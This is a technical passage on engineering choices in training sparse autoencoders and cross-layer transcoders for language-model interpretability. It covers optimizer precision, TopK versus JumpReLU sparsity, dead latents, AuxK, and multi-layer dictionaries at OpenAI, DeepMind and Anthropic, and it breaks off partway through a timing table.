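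Gao and colleagues needed gradient clipping to prevent instability and divergence at higher learning rates on GPT-4 activations, but did not use it for GPT-2 small. Clipping substantially affected L(C) but not L(N). This would make sense if clipping mainly makes high learning rates safe, since the best learning rate for L(N) is lower. Anthropic clips the gradient norm to 1. In April 2024 it suggested that better initialization might make clipping unnecessary, because the initial error of its SAEs grew with the number of latents.

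Removing extremely long input vectors directly addresses one cause of such jumps. Both the error and the latent values grow with the length of the input, so the gradient grows with the square of that length. chanind-goodfire measured vectors at the start of a sequence that were about 14 times as long as ordinary ones in Gemma-2-2B and 55 times as long in Qwen2.5-3B. One of the Qwen vectors could contribute as much to the gradient as 3,000 ordinary tokens, more than a whole batch of 2,048. *Qwen-Scope* filtered out extremely long vectors, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* dropped any longer than ten times a reference length.

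Averaging the weights addresses the noise that remains when nothing has gone wrong. After every step, OpenAI updated a second copy of the weights:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar{w} + 0.001\,w.$$

The copy averages the weights over roughly the last 1,000 steps, or 131 million tokens at OpenAI's batch size, so random movements largely cancel out. Gao and colleagues found that this let them use slightly higher learning rates. Early in training, the average is usually worse than the current weights because it includes older, less trained ones. For L(C), where runs can be short, they therefore evaluated both and took the lower loss.

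### Storing Adam's averages in fewer bits

Rounding can also distort Adam's updates, and the damage is easy to miss. chanind-goodfire trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens at different precisions. The comparison below uses the reconstruction error on sequence-start tokens, which were absent from the training data, relative to a run entirely in 32 bits:

| Weights | Adam's moments | Relative error |
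|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 32-bit | 0.99 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.22 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.1 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integers | 23 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 66 |

Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so small changes are preserved on average instead of being lost every time. It needed no extra memory and made each training step only 1.6% longer at a million latents.

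Plain 8-bit integers had no detectable effect on 113 standard probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can predict a label. A team that checks only average quality would miss the failure. How much the failure matters depends on whether anyone will apply the SAE to such unusual inputs, which were not in its training data. Sixteen-bit moments avoid most of the problem and would still save 512 GiB in the running example.

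Learned thresholds are more sensitive to rounding in 8-bit optimizer moments. In a test with JumpReLU, the SAE averaged 17 active latents per token with full-precision moments and 70 with 8-bit moments when all other settings were the same. Rounding made the threshold updates about 13 times smaller, so the thresholds rose too slowly to switch latents off. In a shorter test with one random seed, keeping only the thresholds' moments in 32-bit brought sparsity close to normal. For 16.8 million latents, those moments would take 128 MiB.

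## TopK or a learned threshold, and the cost of dead latents

TopK fixes the number of active latents in advance, while with JumpReLU the number depends on learned thresholds. The two rules suit different hardware and software. Many latents may end up dead under either rule.

### Fixed counts and local thresholds

TopK's lists of active latents have a fixed length, so a program can reserve memory for them in advance.

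JumpReLU's lists of active latents start out very long and shrink as the thresholds take effect. DeepMind started every threshold at 0.001, for inputs with an average squared length of one. On Gemma 2 9B's 3,584-number vectors, a random unit-length encoder direction gives pre-activations with a typical size of 0.017, so about 48% of latents should fire on each token at first. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, that is about 62,000 per token, hundreds of times more than at the end of training and too many for sparse kernels to be useful.

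A threshold avoids the all-gather that a sliced TopK dictionary needs. It also avoids ranking the pre-activations with a partial sort, an operation that Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind call "relatively expensive".

On a GPU, TopK selection should add little time. At d = 4,096, computing one pre-activation takes 8,192 operations, or about 52 picoseconds on an A100 at half its peak speed. Reading the 2-byte result back from memory takes about 1 picosecond, so each pass over the pre-activations adds about 2% to the time for the encoder product, whatever the width of the dictionary. An exact selection may take several passes, and TPUs are built for dense multiplication, not sorting. In their TopK experiments, DeepMind's researchers used an approximate selection, which can miss a few of the largest values but was much faster than the exact version and gave similar results.

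### OpenAI's reasons for TopK

Gao and colleagues chose TopK partly to get rid of the L1 penalty, which makes active latents too weak. Suppose a single latent should have the value a. With an L1 coefficient of λ, training minimizes

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

and the minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so the latent always falls short by λ/2. To measure this shrinkage in trained SAEs, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and adjusted only the latents' values to reduce the error. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in reconstruction between the two, so TopK must also choose better latents or learn better directions.

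Another reason for using TopK was that it controls L0 directly, which makes SAEs easier to compare and avoids tuning an L1 coefficient. TopK also reconstructed better than ReLU at equal sparsity, by a margin that grew with the number of latents. Its activations were easier to interpret because it sets weak ones to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted simple text patterns to each latent, and these matched over 1.5 times as many of its activations under TopK as under ReLU, with only slightly lower precision.

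OpenAI has not given kernel speed as a reason for choosing TopK. It describes its kernels in a separate appendix, as a way to exploit sparse latents, and doesn't connect them to that choice. A fixed k makes such kernels easier to write, which may have influenced the choice.

TopK gives every token exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the token is. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and would rather fix only the average number of latents per token. TopK SAEs also adapt to the k used in training. Allowing slightly more latents after training still improves reconstruction, but allowing many more makes it substantially worse. Adding a second loss term, computed with 4k latents and given one-eighth of the weight, solved this but made reconstruction at k slightly worse.

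### DeepMind's reasons for JumpReLU

Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU throughout their release because it offers a slightly better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction than the alternatives and lets the number of active latents vary by token. DeepMind's original JumpReLU paper also cites training efficiency, since the method needs neither a partial sort nor an auxiliary loss. OpenAI published no speed argument for TopK.

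A latent's pre-activation may be slightly positive even when its concept is absent, and ReLU passes on any positive value. Lowering the encoder bias removes these false positives but also weakens the latent when the concept is present. A threshold sets values below it to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

Training a threshold takes a trick, because moving it slightly usually changes nothing for a given token, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its gradient:

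$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\bigr)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, and $I_i$ is how much the squared error would rise if the SAE dropped an activation exactly at the threshold. The program estimates the gradient from tokens whose pre-activations lie in a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

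The threshold stops moving when a borderline activation reduces the error by λ on average. For a latent whose direction is orthogonal to all the others, an activation of size θ removes θ² of error, so the threshold settles at √λ. The number of latents above their thresholds depends on the data, so you cannot calculate L0 from λ before training.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the rules by training SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B activations from 8 billion tokens, at three sites in each of three layers. JumpReLU reconstructed the activations as well as TopK at equal sparsity, and often slightly better. Five people rated latents from both kinds of SAE as similarly interpretable. The paper calls JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods.

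OpenAI had found TopK the best overall in its tests a month earlier. Those tests included ProLU, an earlier threshold method trained with a different approximation to the gradient, but not DeepMind's version. Each laboratory's preferred rule came out ahead in the tests that laboratory ran, by a small margin in DeepMind's case.

### Anthropic's move from L1 to JumpReLU

Anthropic switched from ReLU with an L1 penalty to JumpReLU in the training recipe it published in January 2025. Anthropic credits techniques from DeepMind's paper and describes the new setup as an improvement, but says it has not extensively tested the individual choices. The recipe doesn't compare JumpReLU with TopK or mention hardware.

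The recipe differs from DeepMind's in how it charges for active latents. Its penalty is

$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\bigl(4\, z_i\, \lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert_2\bigr).$$

This penalty behaves like an L1 penalty for weak latents but levels off as a latent gets stronger. A latent with a scaled value of 0.5 incurs 96% of the maximum penalty, so the sum is close to a count of active latents, and strong latents hardly shrink. Anthropic also uses the approximate gradient at the threshold to train the rest of the SAE, while DeepMind uses it only to train the thresholds.

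The coefficient $\lambda_S$ rises from zero throughout training, so the pressure toward sparsity is strongest at the end. A team using this recipe may not know its final L0 until the run is nearly over.

### Reaching a target L0

DeepMind could tolerate an imprecise L0 because training an SAE with 131,072 latents took about a day on eight TPUs, and the release was meant to include several sparsity levels anyway. In the running example, each attempt to reach a target L0 would occupy 512 A100s for 19 hours even with sparse kernels, so direct control of L0 matters much more at that size.

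A JumpReLU SAE can also aim for a target. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with

$$\lambda \left(\frac{\lVert z \rVert_0}{L_0^{target}} - 1\right)^2,$$

and their SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B ended close to their targets with λ = 1. McDougall and colleagues adopted a rescaled version for Gemma Scope 2 and added a second penalty for latents that fire too often, which they count as another advantage of JumpReLU. They raised the sparsity coefficient over 50,000 steps, compared with 10,000 in the first release.

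The formula applies to each token separately, so it also penalizes variation in L0 between tokens. The average squared distance from the target equals the squared distance of the mean L0 from the target plus the variance of L0. A strong penalty would therefore push every token toward the same L0, which undermines one of DeepMind's reasons for using thresholds.

L0 can also drift from its target when conditions change. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a JumpReLU SAE with a target of 256 ended with 122 and 203 active latents at the two highest noise levels, because noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, it overshot the target by 30%, while TopK stayed at its chosen k throughout.

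BatchTopK is a compromise that fixes only the average L0 across a batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports better reconstruction than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and about the same as JumpReLU, without a sweep over penalties. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on another set of Gemma 2 2B SAEs. The two behaved similarly at low L0, but at high L0 JumpReLU did much better on probing tasks that use only a few latents.

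Recent releases still use both rules. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK with k = 50 or 100, while the Qwen3 SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* use JumpReLU with a target L0.

### The comparison on Qwen3-8B

The strongest published evidence against JumpReLU comes from cross-layer transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues trained them on 3.2 billion tokens, with 32,768 latents for each of Qwen3-8B-Base's 36 layers (1.18 million in total). Every version had a target of 360 active latents per token across all layers.

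| Sparsity rule | Active latents | FVU | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| BatchTopK, during training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% |
| BatchTopK, with fixed thresholds afterwards | 289 | 29.04% | not given |

JumpReLU had the highest error even though it used a quarter more latents per token than TopK. Zhuo and colleagues used DeepMind's newer target penalty, which weakens as L0 approaches the target. At 452 active latents, the penalty was too weak to outweigh the gain in reconstruction from keeping each latent, so L0 stopped falling. A larger penalty coefficient would have brought L0 closer to 360, but they found that many latents die if L0 falls too quickly.

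Part of the problem may be the penalty's scale. The reconstruction loss sums squared errors over 36 layers, and each layer's vectors have an average squared length of about 4,096. At 452 active latents, the penalty equals about 0.16% of the total squared length of those vectors. DeepMind's single-layer penalty would equal about 6.5% for the same percentage overshoot, or roughly 40 times as much relative to the data. That would help explain why DeepMind's SAEs ended near their targets.

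The early part of training may have been too harsh, however. Given the initial weights and thresholds, about 48% of the latents should fire on each token at the start, or 565,000 instead of 360. With this penalty, the charge for one more active latent is

$$\frac{4\lambda\,(L_0 - L_0^{target})}{L_0^{target}},$$

or about 6,300λ at the start. Zhuo and colleagues raised λ gradually over 100,000 small batches, but if L0 stayed at its initial level, the charge would pass its final value after about 16. DeepMind's original penalty charges λ for each active latent no matter how far L0 is from any target. Its SAEs also began with about half their latents active, and few of them died.

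The dead latents account for only part of JumpReLU's higher error. Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU scales as $m^{-0.16}$ and as $k^{-0.13}$, where m is the number of latents per layer and k is the number of active latents. By these fits, cross-layer TopK with 452 active latents would have an FVU of about 26.3%. Reducing its live latents to JumpReLU's level would raise that to about 28.5%, still well below JumpReLU's 32.17%. Some of the remaining gap may come from training settings that suited JumpReLU poorly, since all versions shared a learning rate and schedule.

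Switching BatchTopK to fixed thresholds after training also seems to raise FVU less in single-layer SAEs than it did on Qwen3-8B, where the increase was two percentage points. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* tested a similar switch on several single-layer SAEs with 64 active latents. The largest drop in explained variance was 0.7 percentage points, from 0.8577 to 0.8511, in an ordinary TopK SAE.

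For single-layer SAEs, DeepMind's direct comparison is therefore better evidence about reconstruction than the Qwen3-8B results, and the two rules performed almost equally well in it. The cross-layer results do show how badly a threshold can perform when its penalty is hard to tune. That risk alone is a good reason for a team that can do only one full-size run to choose TopK.

### What dead latents cost

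A dead latent takes up as much memory as a live one, and even with sparse kernels the encoder computes its pre-activation for every token. The cost of training is therefore roughly proportional to the total number of latents, and the cost per live latent rises as more of them die:

| Dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents | Cost per live latent, relative to no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 16.8 million latents, with remedies | 7% | 15.6 million | 1.1 times |
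| Qwen3-8B cross-layer transcoder, JumpReLU | 41% | 0.7 million | 1.7 times |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 33.6 million latents | 65% | 12 million | 2.9 times |
| GPT-2 small, 2.1 million latents, no remedies | up to 90% | 0.2 million | 10 times |

If Claude 3 Sonnet's vectors had 4,096 numbers, its largest SAE would have used about 2.6 TiB for the weights, gradients and moments of latents that were dead at the end of training. Training only 12 million latents would have used less memory but would not have been equivalent, because some of those would have died too, as about 35% did in Templeton and colleagues' SAE with 4.2 million latents.

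These percentages depend on how long a latent must go without firing to count as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, found that BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents at an L0 of 15, even with a loss to revive them. Many of these latents still fired, but too rarely to count as alive.

The sparsity rule alone doesn't determine how many latents die. Gao and colleagues' ReLU baselines had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer. They periodically reset the baselines' dead latents on GPT-2 small and introduced the L1 penalty gradually on GPT-4. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that studies comparing TopK with Gated SAEs, a relative of JumpReLU, have conflicting results on dead latents and differ in how they try to prevent them.

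### Tied initialization

OpenAI attributes most of its reduction in dead latents to a combination of tied initialization and AuxK. Tied initialization costs nothing during training:

1. The program draws a random decoder direction of length one for each latent.
2. It points the latent's encoder direction the same way.
3. Training then updates the two directions separately.

When a latent's encoder and decoder directions are similar, it adds something resembling the input it fires on to the reconstruction. If the directions are unrelated, the latent is as likely to increase the error as to reduce it, and training may push it below the cutoff permanently.

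At initialization in the running example, among 16.8 million random encoder directions, the 128 closest to a given input have an average cosine of about 0.07 with it. If the decoder directions are tied to the encoder's, summing those 128 directions, each weighted by its cosine, gives a squared error of about 0.77 times the input's squared length. With unrelated decoder directions, the error is about 1.64 times the squared length, which is worse than outputting zero.

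Gao and colleagues found that tying also substantially lowered the final reconstruction error. DeepMind uses tying too, as does Anthropic's January 2025 recipe for SAEs, with a smaller scale for the encoder. Anthropic described tying in April 2024, in the training notes that Templeton and colleagues cite for their method. The Sonnet SAEs therefore probably started with tied directions, but 65% of the latents in the largest one still died.

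### AuxK

AuxK gives dead latents a task of their own: reconstructing whatever the live ones missed. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. The program keeps track of how many tokens have passed since each latent last fired. It flags a latent as dead after about 10 million.
2. The SAE reconstructs the input as usual, leaving an error r = x − x̂ for each token.
3. Among the dead latents only, the program picks the $k_{aux}$ with the largest pre-activations, typically 512.
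4. The decoder turns these into an estimate $\hat{r}$ of the error.
5. Training adds the squared error of this estimate to the loss with a small weight α, typically 1/32:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert_2^2.$$

The second term gives the chosen latents a gradient even though they did not fire. As they get better at predicting the error, their pre-activations can grow until they enter the ordinary top k. OpenAI normalizes this term separately for each token because the size of the error changes during training. At its batch size, the 10-million-token window lasts 76 steps, so latents can start receiving this gradient soon after they stop firing. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the same window lasts about 2,400 steps.

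AuxK adds only about 10% overhead to training, according to Gao and colleagues, because it reuses the pre-activations the encoder has already computed. In the running example, the extra sparse products for 512 latents add only about 0.01% to the arithmetic. Much of the added time could come from summing $\hat{r}$ across devices, which would take 21 milliseconds with two copies of the dictionary, compared with 225 milliseconds for the encoder product.

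AuxK takes much more compute without sparse kernels. A dense implementation needs three more large matrix products: one to decode the dead latents, one for their gradients and one for the decoder's gradient. An ordinary dense step has six, so AuxK would add about 50% to the arithmetic. JumpReLU has no auxiliary loss, and this is a bigger advantage for a team that uses dense products, as DeepMind probably did, although DeepMind doesn't make this argument.

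At large scale, the AuxK loss was very occasionally NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for undefined operations such as zero divided by zero. A NaN spreads to every result computed from it, so one bad value could reach all the gradients and then the weights, ending the run. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set the AuxK loss to zero whenever this happened, but they don't explain the cause. One possible cause is dividing by the size of each token's error, which could be close to zero.

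Later projects have found that AuxK works well in many settings. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, SAEs trained without it on three layers of Qwen3-8B had 61% to 83% dead latents after 50 million tokens, while the main runs that used it had almost none. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. With 64 active latents, AuxK cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38.

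In OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 small, if the SAE used AuxK, tied initialization or both, the share of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell. OpenAI stopped training the SAE with 16 million latents before it converged, so some of the 7% of latents that were still dead might have revived with more training.

### Latents that start out dead

AuxK works less well when a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many such cases to the average activation vector μ. The pre-activation of a new latent with encoder direction w splits into two parts:

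$$\pi = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first part is the same for every token. Suppose one coordinate is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. An encoder weight of 0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to a latent's pre-activation, so the latent fires on every token, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the latent never fires.

Simon and colleagues measured the problem by the ratio γ of the length of μ to the size of the variation around it. Under TopK, a large offset also lets the same few latents win on every token. When γ is large, the share of latents that are dead before training starts is approximately

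$$\Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C depends on the number of tokens checked. For 10 million tokens, C is about 5.2. At γ = 4, the formula gives 87% for 8,192 latents with 64 active, and 99.9% for the running example. The same offset is therefore more damaging in a wider dictionary.

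AuxK helped latents that were repeatedly outranked for the top k, but not those whose pre-activations were always negative. The latter recovered only as the SAE's bias learned the data's average vector. In tests with a high γ, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. Subtracting the average from the data before training removed the problem. On ESM3, a protein model, this reduced the share of latents dead at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero.

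*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) tried to fix AuxK. If the program applies a ReLU to the dead latents' values before decoding them, negative values become zero and get no gradient. Letting a small fraction of each negative value through restored the gradient in a synthetic test.

Language models seem to suffer less from this problem. GPT-2's γ is below 1, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. Their dictionaries were far narrower than OpenAI's, though. OpenAI's recipe also removes most of any offset from the start by setting the bias that the SAE subtracts from its input to the geometric median of a data sample, a kind of average that outliers hardly affect.

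Anthropic instead adjusts each latent's encoder bias before training so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/n of tokens, where n is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents therefore fire on each token at first, regardless of n. Anthropic thinks this is important for avoiding dead latents. With 16.8 million latents, each would initially fire about 6,000 times in 10 million tokens. Zhuo and colleagues could not use this method for their JumpReLU baseline because their dictionaries had no bias terms.

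Anthropic also adds a small penalty whenever a latent does not fire, and found it extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. Zhuo and colleagues used this penalty with the same coefficient, but 41.2% of their JumpReLU latents still died. On each token, the penalty applies to nearly every latent, while AuxK trains only 512. A team using sparse kernels would therefore need a separate way to compute the penalty's gradient, or lose much of the kernels' advantage.

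## Training dictionaries that span many layers

An SAE describes the activations of a single layer, so it can't show how the latents in one layer give rise to those in the next. Researchers who trace these connections, known as circuits, often use dictionaries that cover many layers. If every layer gets the same number of latents, the size of such a dictionary grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. One with about a million latents can take up as much memory as an ordinary SAE with more than ten million.

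### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

The residual stream carries information forward, so the same concept appears in many layers. Researchers who study a circuit by training a separate SAE on each layer and looking for connections between their latents can therefore find several latents for the same concept. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model combines two concepts into a third and all three persist for several layers. Separate SAEs need 13 latents to describe this, and most of the connections only link a concept to its copy in the next layer. Three latents would be enough if each could represent its concept in every layer.

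A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary whose latents can read from several layers and write to several layers. In its basic form, every layer $\ell$ contributes to a latent's pre-activation, and every latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer:

$$\pi = \sum_{\ell} W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{enc}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell}\, z + b_{dec}^{\ell}.$$

This form uses information from later layers to reconstruct earlier ones, so it is awkward to use for explaining cause and effect. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones.

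A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) follows the same rule but predicts what the MLPs do. Each latent reads the input of one layer's MLP and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}.$$

A trained CLT can therefore stand in for the model's MLPs. If the researcher holds the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, each latent affects the pre-activations of later latents linearly, so its contribution is easy to calculate. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, used this method to map how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular outputs.

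On an 18-layer model, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues found that a basic crosscoder needed about twice the compute of separate SAEs to reach the same loss at large compute budgets, although it described the whole model with far fewer active latents. They also restricted each latent to a window of neighboring layers, but the loss changed steadily with window size, so no size stood out as a good compromise. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs performed better than or comparably to separate transcoders for each layer, given the same training compute.

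### How the costs grow

Take a CLT with L layers, m latents per layer and activation vectors of d numbers. Each token supplies the input and output of every MLP, or 2L vectors. The encoder has one m × d matrix per layer. In the decoder, latents in the first layer write to L layers, those in the second to L − 1, and those in the last to one, which makes L(L + 1)/2 matrices. Ignoring biases, the total number of parameters is

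$$md\left[L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right] = md\,\frac{L(L+3)}{2}.$$

The number of parameters grows quadratically with the number of layers, L, because adding layers increases both the number of latents and the number of layers each latent writes to. If the total number of latents stayed fixed, the number of parameters would grow only linearly. Dense arithmetic grows at the same rate as the number of parameters, since the matrix products use every parameter once per token.

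The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base has 36 layers, with m = 32,768 and d = 4,096. The next table compares it with CLTs for hypothetical models with half and twice as many layers:

| Layers | Vectors per token | Encoder parameters | Decoder parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36 | 2.4 billion | 23 billion |
| 36 | 72 | 4.8 billion | 89 billion |
| 72 | 144 | 9.7 billion | 353 billion |

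The Qwen dictionary, a CLT with 1.18 million latents, has 94 billion parameters, 95% of them in the decoder. A single-layer SAE with the same d would need 11.5 million latents to have as many parameters. In 32-bit precision, the CLT's weights, gradients and Adam moments take up 1.37 TiB.

The input data also become harder to store. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025) estimates that activations from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take up more than 130 TB for a billion tokens. This matches storing 32 vectors of 2,048 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number.

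Shuffling that much data takes a lot of resources, and researchers disagree about whether it is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues shuffle individual tokens and found that their CLTs were significantly worse without this, though they suspect that a partial shuffle would work just as well. The joint report found that omitting shuffling entirely had little effect on the final dictionary but made training less stable. Neither source gives measurements. Batch size could explain part of the difference, since the joint report suggests that shuffling matters less with large batches.

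Traffic between devices also grows, because devices that split the latents must sum their partial reconstructions for all L layers instead of one. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if each accelerator holds the same number of parameters, a CLT requires the same amount of arithmetic per accelerator as a single-layer transcoder but L times the network bandwidth.

Data parallelism would be far worse. The ratio between the gradients it exchanges and the reconstructions is

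$$\frac{md\,L(L+3)/2}{B L d} = \frac{m(L+3)}{2B},$$

which equals the earlier 2n/B for a single layer. For the Qwen dictionary with batches of 8,192 tokens, the gradients are 78 times as large as the reconstructions.

Sharing decoders is one way to avoid quadratic growth. The joint report describes an "incremental" CLT in which each layer applies a single decoder to the sum of the latents from that layer and all earlier ones. This would reduce the Qwen dictionary from 94 billion parameters to 9.7 billion. In tests on GPT-2, incremental CLTs performed about as well as single-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters. Adding a linear connection from each MLP's input to its output made them comparable to ordinary CLTs of equal size. The researchers were still investigating what these results mean, and the large CLTs published since have kept separate decoders.

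### DeepMind's methods in Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind trained multi-layer dictionaries for Gemma Scope 2, its December 2025 release for the Gemma 3 models. McDougall and colleagues describe three measures to keep the costs manageable:

- They used a variant of OpenAI's sparse kernels, which read only the active latents' decoder directions. This made the effective amount of computation grow approximately in proportion to L.
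- They split the decoder weights among many devices.
- They used as little data parallelism as possible, to avoid exchanging the gradients.

The joint report contains an earlier account of DeepMind's sparse decoder. Each device holds a slice of the latents from every layer. In the BatchTopK version, each of G devices keeps its kB/G strongest activations for a batch of B tokens, where k is the target number of active latents per token across all layers. Each device multiplies these activations by its own part of the decoder, and the devices then sum the results.

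The equal quotas give every device arrays of the same fixed size, which suits JAX, the library DeepMind uses. They also remove the need to compare candidates across devices. One layer can still receive more activations than another because every device has latents from all layers. But latents on different devices no longer compete, so a weak latent can stay active on one device while a stronger one on another device does not. DeepMind was unsure whether this harmed its dictionaries.

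According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the dictionaries in the final release use JumpReLU, so the number of active latents varies. DeepMind has not explained how it adapted its sparse decoder to this variation.

Even with these measures, multi-layer dictionaries take much more compute to train than single-layer ones. McDougall and colleagues therefore initialized theirs from SAEs they had already trained. Those SAEs used Matryoshka training, which makes the first latents work as a smaller dictionary on their own, so the team could combine the first latents from each SAE into one dictionary.

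Simply joining them produced redundant latents, because SAEs in different layers had learned the same concepts. The team solved this as follows:

1. It starts with the earliest layer's SAE and selects latents from the beginning of its list.
2. For each selected latent, it takes the dot product of the latent's decoder direction with the encoder directions in later SAEs. A high value means that the selected latent's output would strongly activate the later latent, so the two probably represent the same concept.
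3. It rules out the most similar latents in the later layers.
4. It moves on to the next layer and selects from the latents that remain.

The combined dictionary initially has too many active latents per token. For example, parts of 26 SAEs with 20 active latents each would together activate 520, but DeepMind's targets for its CLTs were 50 and 150. A sudden drop could destabilize training, so the team started with a target L0 equal to the sum of the selected latents' L0 values and lowered it over 50,000 steps, or about 205 million tokens at DeepMind's batch size of 4,096.

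McDougall and colleagues say that this approach reduces training time, because single-layer SAEs train faster and are easier to run in parallel, but they don't report how much time it saves. They show that a crosscoder's decoder directions stayed fairly similar to their initial values throughout training, which suggests that the SAEs provided a good starting point. It could also mean that training settled on a nearby solution and missed a better one farther away. A run from random weights would help distinguish these explanations.

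DeepMind released CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For every model size, up to 27 billion, it released weakly causal crosscoders that cover just four layers. It doesn't explain the limit, but the memory and storage a larger CLT needs are an obvious reason. The widest CLTs have 524,288 latents. If that is the total across all layers, the one for the 1-billion-parameter model has about 9 billion parameters, and one with as many latents for the largest model, which has 62 layers and d = 5,376, would have about 92 billion. Each token would also supply 11 times as much activation data. The average latent in a four-layer crosscoder needs only 3.5 vectors of weights, compared with 32.5 in a 62-layer CLT.

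Google DeepMind recommends the single-layer transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 for circuit analysis, even though McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders produced simpler circuits. The single-layer transcoders cover every layer of every model in the release. The full release required about 110 petabytes of storage according to Google DeepMind (2025), roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope. DeepMind hasn't said how much of this was for multi-layer dictionaries.

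### Splitting the decoder by output dimension

Ameisen and colleagues suggested a way to avoid summing reconstructions across devices, but hadn't implemented it. In their scheme, the encoder stays split by latent, while each device holds a slice of every latent's decoder direction instead of the complete directions for some latents. The joint report describes a version that EleutherAI built, and Zhuo and colleagues based their own on the report's notes.

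In the algorithm from Zhuo and colleagues, R devices process a batch of B tokens, and K latents are active per token across all layers:

1. Each device computes the pre-activations of its own latents, m/R in each layer. It scores each one by multiplying its positive part by the length of the latent's decoder directions for all layers combined.
2. The devices find each token's K highest scores by gathering K candidates from every device, as for a single-layer TopK SAE.
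3. The devices share the active latents, so that each has the complete list of values, token numbers, latent numbers and layer numbers.
4. Each device reconstructs d/R coordinates of the MLP output for every layer.
5. Each device computes the squared error on its own coordinates, and the devices add up these errors.

If R were 128, each device would reconstruct 32 of Qwen3-8B's 4,096 coordinates in all 36 layers. A complete reconstruction has 36 × 4,096 = 147,456 numbers per token, while the list in step 3 has only 360 × 4 = 1,440. In the backward pass, the devices must also combine their gradients for the active latents, because each device's gradients reflect only its own coordinates' contribution to the error.

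Zhuo and colleagues also calculate how much arithmetic the sparse decoder avoids. Per token, the totals across all devices are

$$C_{dense} = 2Lmd\,(3L+5), \qquad C_{sparse} \approx 2d\,\bigl[2Lm + 3K(L+1)\bigr].$$

Each encoder parameter takes four operations, two for the forward pass and two for its gradient. Each decoder parameter takes six per dense pass, and there are two passes because the auxiliary loss for dead latents requires a separate reconstruction. In the sparse formula, the decoder term depends on K rather than the total number of latents.

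For the Qwen dictionary, the count falls from 1.09 trillion operations per token to 19.7 billion, a factor of 56. The decoder then accounts for less than 2% of the total, so almost all the remaining arithmetic grows linearly with L. DeepMind's sparse kernels could bring its computation close to linear growth in the same way. The encoder's gradient is still counted as a dense product, so a sparse kernel for it could roughly halve the remaining arithmetic.

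The measured gain was much smaller. Zhuo and colleagues timed training steps on 128 GPUs, whose type they don't name, with 8,192 tokens per batch. Their baseline split both the encoder and the decoder by latent and used dense decoding:

| Method | Step time | Computation and memory access | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both split by latent, dense decoder | 1.025 s | 0.800 s | 0.224 s |
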